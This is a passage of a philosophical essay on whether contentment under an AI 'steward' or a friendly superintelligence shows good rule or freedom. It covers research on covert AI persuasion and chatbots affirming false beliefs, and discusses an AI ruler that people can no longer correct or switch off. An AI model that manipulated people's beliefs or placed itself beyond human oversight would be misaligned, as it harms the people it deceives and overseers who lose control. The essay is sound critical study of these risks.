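Suppose only five directors can give the steward instructions. Kolodny notes that a slave owned collectively by a family may be inferior to each member of the family. In the same way, everyone else would be inferior to each of the five directors. The engineers who built the steward but can no longer change it would probably not be superiors, since Kolodny says that inferiority requires an ongoing relationship. If the steward paid more attention to some citizens' complaints than to others', the favoured citizens might rank above their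 neighbours without giving any orders.

One strength of the theory is that it draws attention to the people who might use an AI to place themselves above everyone else, and whom a satisfied population could easily overlook. It also explains why a landlord who evicts you on a whim insults you in a way that a flood destroying your house doesn't.

But explaining the slave's complaint by his inferiority makes too much depend on whether a human being is at the top. Suppose the kind master dies and leaves his plantation to a machine, which keeps the same gates locked and treats the slave just as gently. The free people in the county still rank above the slave, so suppose the machine comes to rule them too, on the same terms. Nobody now has a human superior, so on this view the slave no longer has a complaint. Yet he still can't leave, and he has less chance than before of changing anything, because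 a human master could at least be shamed or persuaded into freeing him.

Kolodny has two ways to respond. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though less clearly so than being subordinate to a person, and he could say that this is what remains wrong on the plantation. That would be reasonable, but it relies on Pettit's complaint in a case his own doesn't cover. Alternatively, he could allow an AI to count as a superior, since an AI that talks to people, gives them orders and accepts their thanks is more like a master than Procter & Gamble is. But then a talkative steward would wrong its people while a silent one that ran the same courts and kept the same borders closed would not, which is hard to believe.

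The two theories also differ in what they imply for the steward's builders. Suppose the builders must either keep an off switch for themselves or destroy it. Kolodny would object to their keeping it because they would then stand above everyone else, but that objection disappears if they destroy it. Pettit would object to both choices, because keeping the switch leaves everyone else in the builders' power, and destroying it leaves everyone, including the builders, in the steward's power.

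## Whether contentment shows that a ruler is good

Someone unmoved by Pettit's or Kolodny's complaint may still want to know whether the steward is a good ruler, and its people's contentment seems like the obvious evidence that it is. Dew made the same inference about slaveholders. We can assess this inference without deciding what freedom is. It works only if people under a bad ruler would have been less content.

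Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave a reason to doubt that contentment shows that a ruler is good. In the first book of *The Social Contract* (1762), he discusses the claim that a people gains civil tranquillity by submitting to a despot. He asks what the people have gained if the despot's wars and greed do them more harm than their own quarrels did. He adds that there is tranquillity in dungeons too, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived there "very tranquilly, while they were awaiting their turn to be devoured".

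Rousseau says the Greeks lived quietly in the Cyclops's cave while they waited to be eaten, but in Homer they weep and then blind him. Quiet people may also be frightened rather than content. The Cyclops's sheep are closer to the hard case, in which the subjects really are content. A lamb is as placid with a shepherd who is fattening it for Easter as with one who keeps it as a pet, so we can't tell from its placidity which kind of shepherd it has.

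### Approval that the ruler produced

Unlike a lamb raised for Easter, people may find out what their ruler is doing, so a bad ruler who wants them content usually has to influence what they believe and want. The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a rule for such cases in his political essays, collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He thought that a state owes the people it coerces a justification, and that merely having them in its power isn't one. Complaints are a poor guide to who needs a justification. People can demand one over even a weak grievance, while others may never demand one because, as Williams writes in a line quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (Hall, 2013), "people can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise".

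Williams called his rule the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social criticism that studies how ideas keep unjust arrangements going. On the formulation in Aytac's (2021) *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for power must not be produced by that same power. Acceptance produced that way does not count. If a hotel writes its own reviews, they may be accurate and the hotel may be excellent, but a traveller who learns who wrote them knows no more about the hotel than before he read them. The principle likewise removes people's approval from the evidence that their ruler is good, without showing that he is bad.

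Taken strictly, the principle would disqualify even the approval of citizens in a decent democracy, since nearly every state runs schools, and nearly every school teaches children to think well of the state. It helps to apply Williams's test of whether people would keep their belief if they properly understood how they came by it. A woman who learns that she believes in elections partly because her teachers made her recite a pledge may be embarrassed, but she can point to bad governments that voters have thrown out. A man who learns that he believes in royal blood because the king's grandfather burned all the books that denied it has much less reason to keep his belief. Douglass expected most contented slaves to be in the man's position, since he thought masters had to keep them from thinking.

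The test also explains why it matters whether a ruler argues with people or deceives them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning by deceiving them. Someone who finds out that a ruler tricked him will probably be angry, while someone convinced by good reasons loses nothing by remembering where his belief came from.

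People have to apply the test with the standards they have, and a ruler may have shaped those too. Suppose an AI steward brings up its people to believe that nothing better can happen to a child than to have a wise steward form its character. When we tell them that the steward produced their approval, they say they are grateful, and so they pass the test. The test is therefore better at exposing a clumsy ruler than at clearing a skilful one. Sumner's requirement of autonomous satisfaction has much the same problem, because people born under the steward may have no untrained standards to fall back on, just as they may have no untrained desires.

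### Lukes and Elster on who causes contentment

Political scientists once looked for power mainly in open conflicts. In a study of New Haven, Robert Dahl examined whose preferences won when people disagreed over important decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people also keep other people's grievances off the agenda. But to detect this kind of power, they still needed to find grievances. Where everyone seemed to acquiesce, they said, an observer couldn't tell whether the consensus was genuine, and they suggested that it might take a philosopher to analyze the problem.

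Steven Lukes, in *Power* (second edition, 2005), argues that both approaches miss the most effective use of power, which is to prevent grievances from arising by shaping what people believe and want. Control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can do this without measures as extreme as those in *Brave New World*. Lukes objects that treating the absence of grievances as proof of genuine consensus rules out manipulated consensus by definition.

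In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill wrote that nearly every man wanted the woman closest to him to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". He argued that other masters relied on fear to keep their slaves obedient, but men wanted women's feelings as well as their obedience, so they used education to teach girls that a good woman submits and lives for others. If Mill was right, a Victorian wife's contentment was weak evidence that she had a good husband, because her upbringing had prepared her to be content with almost any husband.

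The social theorist Jon Elster warned against concluding too quickly that rulers cause the contentment they benefit from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), which Lukes quotes at length, he argued that people often adapt their desires to their situation without anyone's help. In the fable, the fox unconsciously comes to dislike the grapes he can't reach, and nobody persuades him to. A ruler may benefit from his subjects' resignation, but anyone who accuses him of causing it has to explain how he did so.

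Elster also doubted that rulers could deliberately make people resigned. He thought resignation is one of the mental states we can't bring about by trying, because the attempt gets in the way. Falling asleep is another. Lukes agrees that an accusation of manipulation needs evidence, but he doesn't see why a ruler couldn't deliberately teach people to be resigned. The example of sleep supports him, since a mother who can't make herself fall asleep may be good at getting her baby to sleep. Lukes adds that power can shape people's wants without anyone intending it. For example, a king who promotes the priests he finds agreeable may end up with a church that preaches patience to the poor.

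A survey that Lukes takes from the economist Amartya Sen shows how much people's reports can differ from their actual condition. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows said so, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. When asked only about "indifferent" health, 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows said yes.

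These figures don't show who or what had taught the widows to expect so little. Lukes thinks that power often encourages such attitudes. *The demand and supply of false consciousness* gives an explanation closer to Elster's, in which oppressed people accept the ruling class's ideas because they themselves benefit from believing them. A woman who can't leave a bad marriage may suffer less if she thinks that all marriages are like hers. On this view, the ruling class's control of schools, churches and newspapers doesn't explain her belief.

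The dispute matters a lot for deciding whom to blame, but much less for deciding whether contentment is evidence of good government. If the widows would have reported good health under any government, their reports couldn't show that the government was looking after them, even if no official had ever tried to influence what they thought. Elster's warning may give us reason to clear a ruler of manipulation, but not to think that he rules well.

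### How much contentment should change our minds

Suppose there are a thousand rulers, half of them good, meaning that they govern in their people's interests, and half of them bad. If we know nothing else about them, the chance that a given ruler is good is 50 per cent.

Good rulers produce a contented people with probability 0.95, so 475 of the 500 good rulers have contented peoples. Bad rulers have no special skill at shaping what people want and produce contentment with probability only 0.2, so 100 of the 500 bad rulers have contented peoples. Of the 575 contented peoples, 475 have good rulers. Learning that a people is content therefore raises the chance that its ruler is good to 475 / 575, or about 83 per cent.

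Suppose that bad rulers can shape people's wants, and so produce contentment with probability 0.9. They then have 450 contented peoples instead of 100, and the chance that a contented people has a good ruler is 475 / 925, or about 51 per cent. Contentment is then almost useless as evidence, although good rulers are as likely to produce it as before. The table also includes a case in which half the bad rulers can shape wants.

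| Bad rulers | Chance that a bad ruler's people are content | Chance the ruler is good if they are content | Chance the ruler is good if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None can shape wants | 0.2 | 83% | 6% |
| Half can shape wants | 0.55 | 63% | 10% |
| All can shape wants | 0.9 | 51% | 33% |

Discontent still counts against the ruler in every row. Even when all bad rulers can shape wants, finding that a people is discontented lowers the chance that its ruler is good from 50 to 33 per cent, because a bad ruler is twice as likely as a good one to fail to keep people happy. A defender of the steward therefore can't dismiss dissatisfaction as evidence on the grounds that satisfaction proves nothing.

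The middle row is probably the most realistic, since we seldom know what a ruler is capable of. It includes 275 bad rulers with contented peoples, and 225 of those rulers, or 82 per cent, can shape what their people want. So if we judged rulers by their people's contentment, most of the bad ones we missed would be those best at influencing people.

Surveying more people doesn't help. If the steward ran everyone's schooling, their satisfied answers have a common cause, and we learn hardly anything from a million of them that we couldn't learn from a thousand. A larger survey measures more precisely how content people are, but it doesn't make it any clearer why they are content.

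The example also assumes that good rulers please people slightly more often than bad ones, which could be wrong. A good steward might refuse to shape people's wants and might tell them unwelcome truths about the budget, so that they were content with probability only 0.8. Under a bad steward that told them whatever they liked to hear, the probability might be 0.9. Contentment would then slightly lower the chance that the steward was good, to 47 per cent, and some discontent would be evidence that it was good.

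### What experiments show about AI persuasion

All of this depends on whether an AI could shape what people want, and 0.9 is an invented number. AI systems are persuasive in conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other people. The AI systems persuaded more reliably, even when the experts picked their issues, researched them beforehand and stood to win £1,000. They also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

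But the people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people haven't agreed, using a modest version of Berlin's hidden persuader. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest had the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

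Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have meant shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller shift could not be distinguished from zero. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, yet were no more persuaded.

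This is good evidence that a company can't easily change its customers' politics by slipping remarks into conversations about holidays, but much weaker evidence about a steward. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be discreet, tested it on one issue, and changed only its instructions, not its training. Their participants were adults who had grown up without the chatbot and went on reading and talking to other people. A steward that ran the schools wouldn't have to wait for a child to mention the right topic. The effect of the open conversation is a better guide to what a steward could do with a captive audience, although Velez and colleagues never measured how long it lasted.

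Opinions about basic income also differ from contentment with one's ruler. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations consistently made people less confident in their beliefs, in some cases for up to 21 days, but never made them more confident. If this holds more widely, a steward might find it easier to make its critics doubt their views than to make its supporters enthusiastic. Critics who doubt their views may be easy to govern, but they aren't content in the sense that matters here.

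### What users approve of

A different body of evidence concerns whether people like the AI systems that mislead them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

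- Giving the user false beliefs about reality, for example by agreeing that he is the victim of a conspiracy.
- Making moral judgements for the user, for example by declaring her partner a narcissist.
- Taking over the user's decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that he sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could give the user false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

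Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users rated all three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But they were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't really theirs. These users had often noticed this, and said things like "it wasn't me".

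This fits Williams's test surprisingly well. Users who recognized what had happened to them withdrew their approval, while those who went on believing in the conspiracy were pleased with the chatbot. The finding supports the worry that approval can accompany harm, especially harm that keeps people from noticing it. But it can't show that the chatbot's influence *caused* the approval, because Sharma and colleagues didn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who want a chatbot to agree with them may also give thumbs-up ratings more readily.

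In an experiment reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in both directions. People whose AI argued for the theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than people whose AI argued against it, and they reported more trust in AI. A ruler judged by these ratings would therefore have scored better by misleading people. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But a ruler who controlled the news could stop corrections from reaching people.

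Some evidence also suggests that people take part in the shaping themselves. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the chatbot seldom made things up. Much more often, a user asked it to confirm something he already suspected, it agreed enthusiastically, and he built on its answer. This is closer to Elster's fox than to a tyrant with a plan. The usual training method did not clearly encourage this pattern either. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that developers use to predict which answers people will prefer, choosing answers by its scores made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. A steward could therefore mislead people without intending to, and keep them satisfied, just by giving them the answers they asked for.

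### Contentment that the ruler could not have shaped

A defender of the steward can accept all of this and reply that it applies only to contentment the steward could have shaped. Under the principle about hotels and their reviews, reviews by strangers still count. If we can find people whose wants the steward could not have influenced, the first row of the table applies to them, and their contentment is strong evidence that the steward is good.

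People who arrive as adults are one example. Suppose ten thousand people who grew up under a free press move to the steward's territory, and a year later nearly all of them say they prefer it to the country they left. The steward had no part in their education, and they have lived in both places. We would also need to survey those who had moved away again, since they would include the most disappointed, and to know whether the steward had chosen whom to admit. A year of daily conversation with a persuasive AI may change some minds, so it would be better to ask them after a month as well.

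Comparing districts within the territory can also help. Suppose the steward opens new clinics in half of its districts, chosen at random, and satisfaction with medical care rises only there. All the districts have the same schools and news, so propaganda can't explain the difference. The result would show that the clinics are good, but the steward might still be running the courts badly.

People can also judge some things for themselves, whatever they have been taught. A mother who says that the clinic cured her son's fever has felt his forehead, so she is a much better witness to the cure than to the wisdom of the steward's foreign policy, about which she may know only what the steward has told her.

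If people don't suspect that somebody is shaping their views, that is only weak evidence that nobody is. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot were more likely to call it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and were less keen to go on using it. But the differences were only about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers could detect them only by comparing these users with people who had an ordinary chatbot. Under the steward there may be no such comparison group, and people who feel uneasy can't switch to another steward.

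The kind master's slave can give good evidence of the same limited sort. If he grew up on one plantation, was sold at thirty to another, and is happier within a month, his new master probably treats him better than the old one did. The new master did not shape the slave's wants, so he deserves some credit. How much he deserves depends on how the old master treated the slave. A slave who came from Edward Covey's farm might be happy with a master who whipped him only once a year.

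## Whether a satisfied people loses anything under a good despot

Suppose a ruler passes every fair test. He governs well, and his people are content because he does. Mill discusses this case in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, where he attacks a saying he thought might be as old as British freedom, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed.

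### A people with nothing to decide

Mill grants his opponents a despot whose laws are good, whose judges are fair, whose taxes are light, and whose offices are all held by the best men. He points out that this is a large concession, because such a despot would need to know what was going on in every branch of government and every district, and no king has time for that. An AI steward might manage it, so Mill's concession is more plausible for an AI steward than for a king.

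Mill expects the minds of a passive people ruled by "one man of superhuman mental activity" to decay, because people seldom think hard about a question unless their thinking might make a difference. A subject who worked out a better tax system could at most suggest it, and the people in charge would probably never hear of it. A few scholars would still study for pleasure, officials would learn the working rules of government, and everyone would have a household to manage. But most people would know little about public affairs because they would have no practical experience of them.

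Mill thinks their feelings would shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action". In his view, people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it and put up with bad decisions as they put up with bad weather. He doesn't expect religion to help, because under a despot it becomes a private matter of saving one's own soul.

Mill already assumes that the good despot's subjects are content, so pointing out their contentment does not answer him. The despot he describes forms their minds, and they agree to let him think for them.

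### Dull subjects and helpless subjects

Mill argues that a good despotism harms its people in two separate ways. People who decide nothing become duller, less energetic and more selfish, which is bad for them even if the ruler stays good forever. They also become unable to deal with a bad ruler if they get one. Mill writes that "the despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius", because nearly two generations of mild slavery had left them without the spirit to rebel against a harsher kind. He concludes that in a country that is at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one.

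The Roman example is weaker than it looks because civil wars had killed many of the Romans most likely to resist an emperor. Tiberius might have faced little resistance even if Augustus had been brutal. Mill's other historical evidence is worse, because it rests on the Victorian prejudice that "Oriental" peoples are stagnant. He says that a free people under a good despot would sink to the same condition within a few generations.

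The claim about correction doesn't depend on Rome. Suppose each new ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being bad, and a bad ruler always picks a bad successor. The tenth reign has a 10 per cent chance of being bad if the people throw out every bad ruler along with his chosen heir, but about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they never throw anyone out. A welfarist has to worry about this even if he thinks energy and public spirit are worth nothing in themselves, and so does an instrumentalist like Arneson.

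People under an AI steward couldn't remove it however spirited they were, but they could still lose the ability to make useful complaints. The steward listens to complaints, and people who no longer understand the budget can't tell it what is wrong with the budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes one way this could happen. If AI systems came to draft and interpret the laws, they might write them to suit machines, and citizens would then need an AI's help to understand the rules they lived under.

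The decay would matter even more while people could still switch the system off. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers treating an AI ruler as a kind of trustee, which must act in people's interests and whose powers they can take back. It warns that a large gap in ability between ruler and ruled threatens people's capacity to oversee the ruler and revoke those powers. Improving the AI widens that gap, and if Mill is right, so does being governed well by it, because people become less able.

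### Tocqueville's gentle shepherd

Mill was mainly concerned with people who have no part in public affairs. In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville was at least as concerned with their private affairs. He warned that democratic nations might fall under a despotism so new that he couldn't find a name for it. A Roman emperor could take a man's property or his life, but his tyranny fell heavily on a few people and mostly left the rest to run their own lives. The new despotism would reach everyone and "degrade men without tormenting them".

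Tocqueville calls this power "tutelary", or guardian-like. It keeps people safe, foresees their needs, directs their work, divides their inheritances and helps them enjoy themselves. It would resemble a parent if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries to keep them children. It lets them rejoice, "provided they think of nothing but rejoicing".

Tocqueville says that mild despotism leaves the will "softened, bent, and guided" without breaking it. It seldom forces anyone to do anything, but it covers life with small, complicated rules that each get in people's way a little. People may resist a rare act of great oppression, but petty restrictions come up every day and are never worth a fight, so people gradually give up using their wills. Tocqueville therefore thinks that if we had to choose between freedom in great matters and freedom in small ones, we should be more inclined to keep it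 in the small ones.

A man under the steward might want to build a shed, then to keep bees, then to dig a pond. Each time the steward refuses and offers him something better for the garden, and he has to admit that it is better. No single refusal upsets him. After ten years he has a beautiful garden, but he no longer makes plans for it. By Berlin's standard he has lost the chance to build the shed, keep the bees and dig the pond. Tocqueville would add that he has lost the habit of planning, which wouldn't return as soon as the steward lifted its rules. This goes further than the adaptation of the fox, who stops wanting the grapes but presumably still wants other food.

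Mill would therefore worry more about a steward that ran the courts and the treasury but left people's gardens alone, while Tocqueville would worry more about one that let people vote on the constitution but planned their meals. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up managing their own lives would vote wisely, but he still thought the worst arrangement was to give such power to someone who answers to nobody.

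Both men made predictions about a kind of government neither had seen. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes a similar prediction about an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. He compares the arrangement to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's right to run her own affairs to a guardian. As the AI decides more, he expects people to lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even look after one another. He cites research in which students who handed their work to ChatGPT procrastinated more, remembered less and got lower marks. But students who already procrastinate may be more likely to use a chatbot.

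Krook also gives the best reply to his own argument. An analysis of insurance data found that Waymo's self-driving cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. If everyone came to rely on such cars and forgot how to drive, many lives would be saved. Not every lost skill is a reason to regret the machine that replaced it, so Mill and Tocqueville have to show that the ability to run one's own life and country matters more than the ability to drive.

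### Whether a good ruler could keep people capable

A welfarist can reply that a good despot would know Mill's argument that people's minds decay when they have nothing to do, and would give them something to do. He could open excellent schools, allow a free press and let towns manage their own affairs.

Mill thought that educating the people would end the despotism. He agrees that it would be a despot's best excuse for ruling them, but he says that any real education makes people want to control their own actions. His example is the leading philosophers of the French Enlightenment, who were taught by the Jesuits and still came to want freedom. If Mill is right, a people can't stay both well educated and content under the steward. But one example doesn't establish this, and educated people often let others make decisions for them, as an engineer does when she travels by aeroplane and leaves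 the flying to the pilot.

Mill also thinks a despot who allows free discussion will sooner or later face a hostile majority. If he gives way to it, he becomes a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either crush the opposition or live with a conflict he will eventually lose. The prediction that he will lose assumes he needs his subjects as soldiers and taxpayers, and a steward might not. The majority may also stay friendly for a very long time, as it does in the case we are considering.

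People also seem able to think hard about things they don't control. Football supporters spend hours on tactics without having any say in who plays. Mill would probably call this the knowledge of a dilettante, but voters are a more serious problem for his argument. One vote almost never decides a national election, so if people only thought hard about things they could affect, most citizens of large democracies would have stopped thinking about politics too. Tocqueville's remedy for democracies was to give some administrative work to bodies of ordinary citizens serving temporarily, and to encourage people to form associations. A steward could do the same, putting people in charge of real schools and hospitals and letting them make mistakes.

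If the steward kept its people capable, most of Mill's argument about character would no longer apply to it. The argument shows how a despot could be better, and it is a good reason to distrust any ruler whose people become less capable every year, however content they are, but it doesn't show that nobody should be a despot. Mill excuses a temporary dictator, such as Solon in Athens, if he uses all his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free. The steward might do half of this by making its people able to govern themselves, but never let them do so.

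Mill also says that however much liberty such people enjoyed in practice, they would know they held it "on sufferance" and would legally be slaves, "though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". This objection is very close to Pettit's, and it does not depend on anyone's mind decaying.

### A loss that nobody feels

Suppose the steward doesn't take this trouble, and its people become passive but don't mind. A welfarist can ask who is worse off, since a loss that nobody ever feels may not be a loss.

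Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the right judges of two ways of living are people who have known both, and that such people prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. This test helps with the first generation under the steward, who remember running their own affairs, but their grandchildren have known only one way of living, as have most of the outsiders who pity them. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed has a similar problem, because it is hard to inform a person about a capacity he has never had.

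If parents could easily teach their son to read but instead kept him illiterate and paid servants to read to him, most people would say they had let him down, even if he was happy and didn't miss reading. A welfarist can partly explain this judgment by pointing to the books the son would have enjoyed reading by himself. If the son would have been no happier as a reader, that explanation fails, and the welfarist will say that the parents did him no harm. Many people will disagree, but they are then assuming that a person's abilities matter apart from how satisfied he is, which the welfarist denies.

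The welfarist should at least admit that the son depends on the servants. If they leave, or start changing the stories, he will be in trouble, and he may not notice the changes. People can therefore have good reason to care about an ability they don't miss, because their circumstances may change. This supports Mill's claim about correction, which remains the strongest part of his case. His claim about character still identifies a serious risk, but a careful ruler might avoid it, and a strict welfarist can deny that it matters.

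### What people will pay to decide for themselves

The welfarist has been assuming that people want good results and don't much care who produces them. Economists have tested a small version of this assumption. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to measure how much people value making a decision, apart from what they gain by it. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan. It works as follows:

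1. A player, called the principal, can keep control of a risky project or hand it to an agent. Whoever has control chooses how much effort to make, and more effort costs more but makes success likelier.
2. The principal says how much effort she would make herself. She also names the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over control. At exactly that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.
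3. The experimenters turn her answers into two lotteries, one with the payoffs from keeping control and one with the payoffs from giving it up at her minimum. They don't tell her where the lotteries come from.
4. She says how much each lottery is worth to her. If she cares only about results, she should give the same figure for both.

In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a principal who keeps control has an even chance of 195 points or 75. If she gives it up, she has a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. She is indifferent between these options in the game, but as lotteries with no control at stake, she values the first at 140 points and the second at 160. She therefore demands an extra 20 points to let someone else decide.

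Bartling and colleagues found that their Swiss participants did demand more, and Ferreira and colleagues calculate the average from their data as 27 points. In the French and Japanese experiment, with 521 participants and 274 principals in the analysis, the average was between 19 and 42 points, or 13 to 25 per cent, depending on the country and the version of the game. About 89 per cent of participants put a positive value on control. Bartling and colleagues also found that people valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to their own. If that holds outside the laboratory, people are no happier to let a master decide for them when he wants what they want.

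Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, investigate why people want control. They distinguish three motives: freedom, power and avoiding interference. A person has freedom if his own preferences determine what he gets, and power if they determine what somebody else gets. He suffers interference if somebody else's preferences determine what he gets, even if nobody has removed any of his options.

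Neri and Rommeswinkel ran a card game with 244 students in Cologne. One player bid for the right to choose between two cards, one of which would pay him more. If his bid was too low, the other player chose for both of them from a second pair. The other player would pick the card that suited himself, which was also the better card for the bidder only half the time. When the cards paid 75 and 25 points, the right to choose was therefore worth 25 points to someone who didn't mind risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk separately and, after allowing for it, found that bidders still offered too much. The average excess was about 11 points (about 90 cents), or roughly 20 per cent of the difference between the better and the worse card.

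In one version of the game, the winning bidder had no choice to make and just received a card that paid him the higher amount. Winning stopped the other player from deciding for him but gave him no freedom or power. People overbid about as much in this version as in the others, so Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded that most of them disliked interference. They estimated that this motive best explained the bids of 56 to 77 per cent of participants. The higher figure comes from only 22 bidders, and the lower one from versions in which the researchers couldn't separate a dislike of interference from a love of freedom.

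Ferreira and colleagues reached a different conclusion by replacing the human agent with a computer program. Control was still worth 37 points to the French participants and 41 to the Japanese. It should have been worth much less if people want control because they dislike having another person decide for them. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the result to self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision, and found no clear sign that people wanted independence from others or power over them. The conclusions may differ because the principals in this experiment had already chosen a project and an effort level and may have become attached to their plans, while the Cologne students bid before they knew which card they would want.

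Not everyone feels this way in every setting. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, found that about 20 per cent of participants rejected interference for reasons other than affecting the outcome.

### What a price cannot show

These experiments count against the claim that people lose nothing they care about as long as they get good results. Many people care about deciding for themselves, and a welfarist who respects their preferences should count that preference too. The finding about the computer program suggests that people might also be reluctant to leave decisions to a steward, although the program chose its effort at random and was not wiser than the participants.

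The amounts are modest, however. Choices about cards and small sums of money are weak evidence for a defender of the steward who argues that people would give up control for a gain of a quarter or so. A student who would sell the choice of a card for two euros may not sell the choice of whom to marry at any price. The participants were also adults from countries where people expect to make their own decisions. People whom the steward had brought up not to want control might pay nothing for it.

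None of the experiments tests Pettit's claim, even as a claim about what people want. In each, if the participant gives up control, the other player or the program actually makes the decision. None of them includes someone who, like the kind master, could overrule the participant but never does.

Even a perfect experiment couldn't show whether domination is wrong, because it would measure how much people want control, not who is entitled to it. A contented slave might offer nothing for the right to run his own life. His master, who has a plantation to run, might pay a great deal to keep that right, so he would win if their bids decided the matter.

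## Whether a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us

A defender of unchecked power could object that a plantation master, who needs his slaves' labor, is a poor comparison for an AI that needs nothing from us. Suppose such an AI were far more capable than any human and wished everyone well. People who discuss this case often compare the humans living under the AI to pets.

The comparison of humans to pets goes back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Darrach (1970) reported in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* that Minsky expected a machine to match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. That date was far too early, but Minsky also worried about what would follow. If computers ever got control, he said, people might never get it back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as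 pets". He didn't think we could simply unplug them, because switching off a system that runs a country's whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

Minsky meant this as a warning, but Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, welcomed the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) reports that Wozniak said in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet". He looked forward to being cared for all the time, much as Fitzhugh thought slaves already were.

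### Sparrow's argument

Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, concentrate on what they call the Friendly AI problem. They want to make sure that such an AI would go on caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls this the problem of ensuring that "AI does not eat us", and he argues that solving it would still leave us enslaved. His argument, which relies on Pettit's account of freedom, runs roughly as follows:

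1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked.
2. Nobody could stop it, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
3. If it were friendly, it would leave people alone or interfere only for their good, but only because it wanted to.
4. People who can do as they wish only while somebody more powerful allows it are not free.
5. So a friendly superintelligent AI would make everyone unfree.

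A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt research that might lead to it. He allows that in some circumstances we might be right to become an AI's pets, but he thinks we should regard that prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

The pet is a good example of contentment under unchecked power. Most dogs seem to like their lives, and breeders have long selected for dogs that do. But the example also raises objections that the argument doesn't need. We don't usually think a dog is entitled to run its own life, so someone who hates the idea of being a pet may be objecting to being treated as stupid, or to ranking below another creature, which is closer to Kolodny's complaint than to Pettit's. Sparrow's argument has to work for an AI that treats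 people with great respect and never condescends to them.

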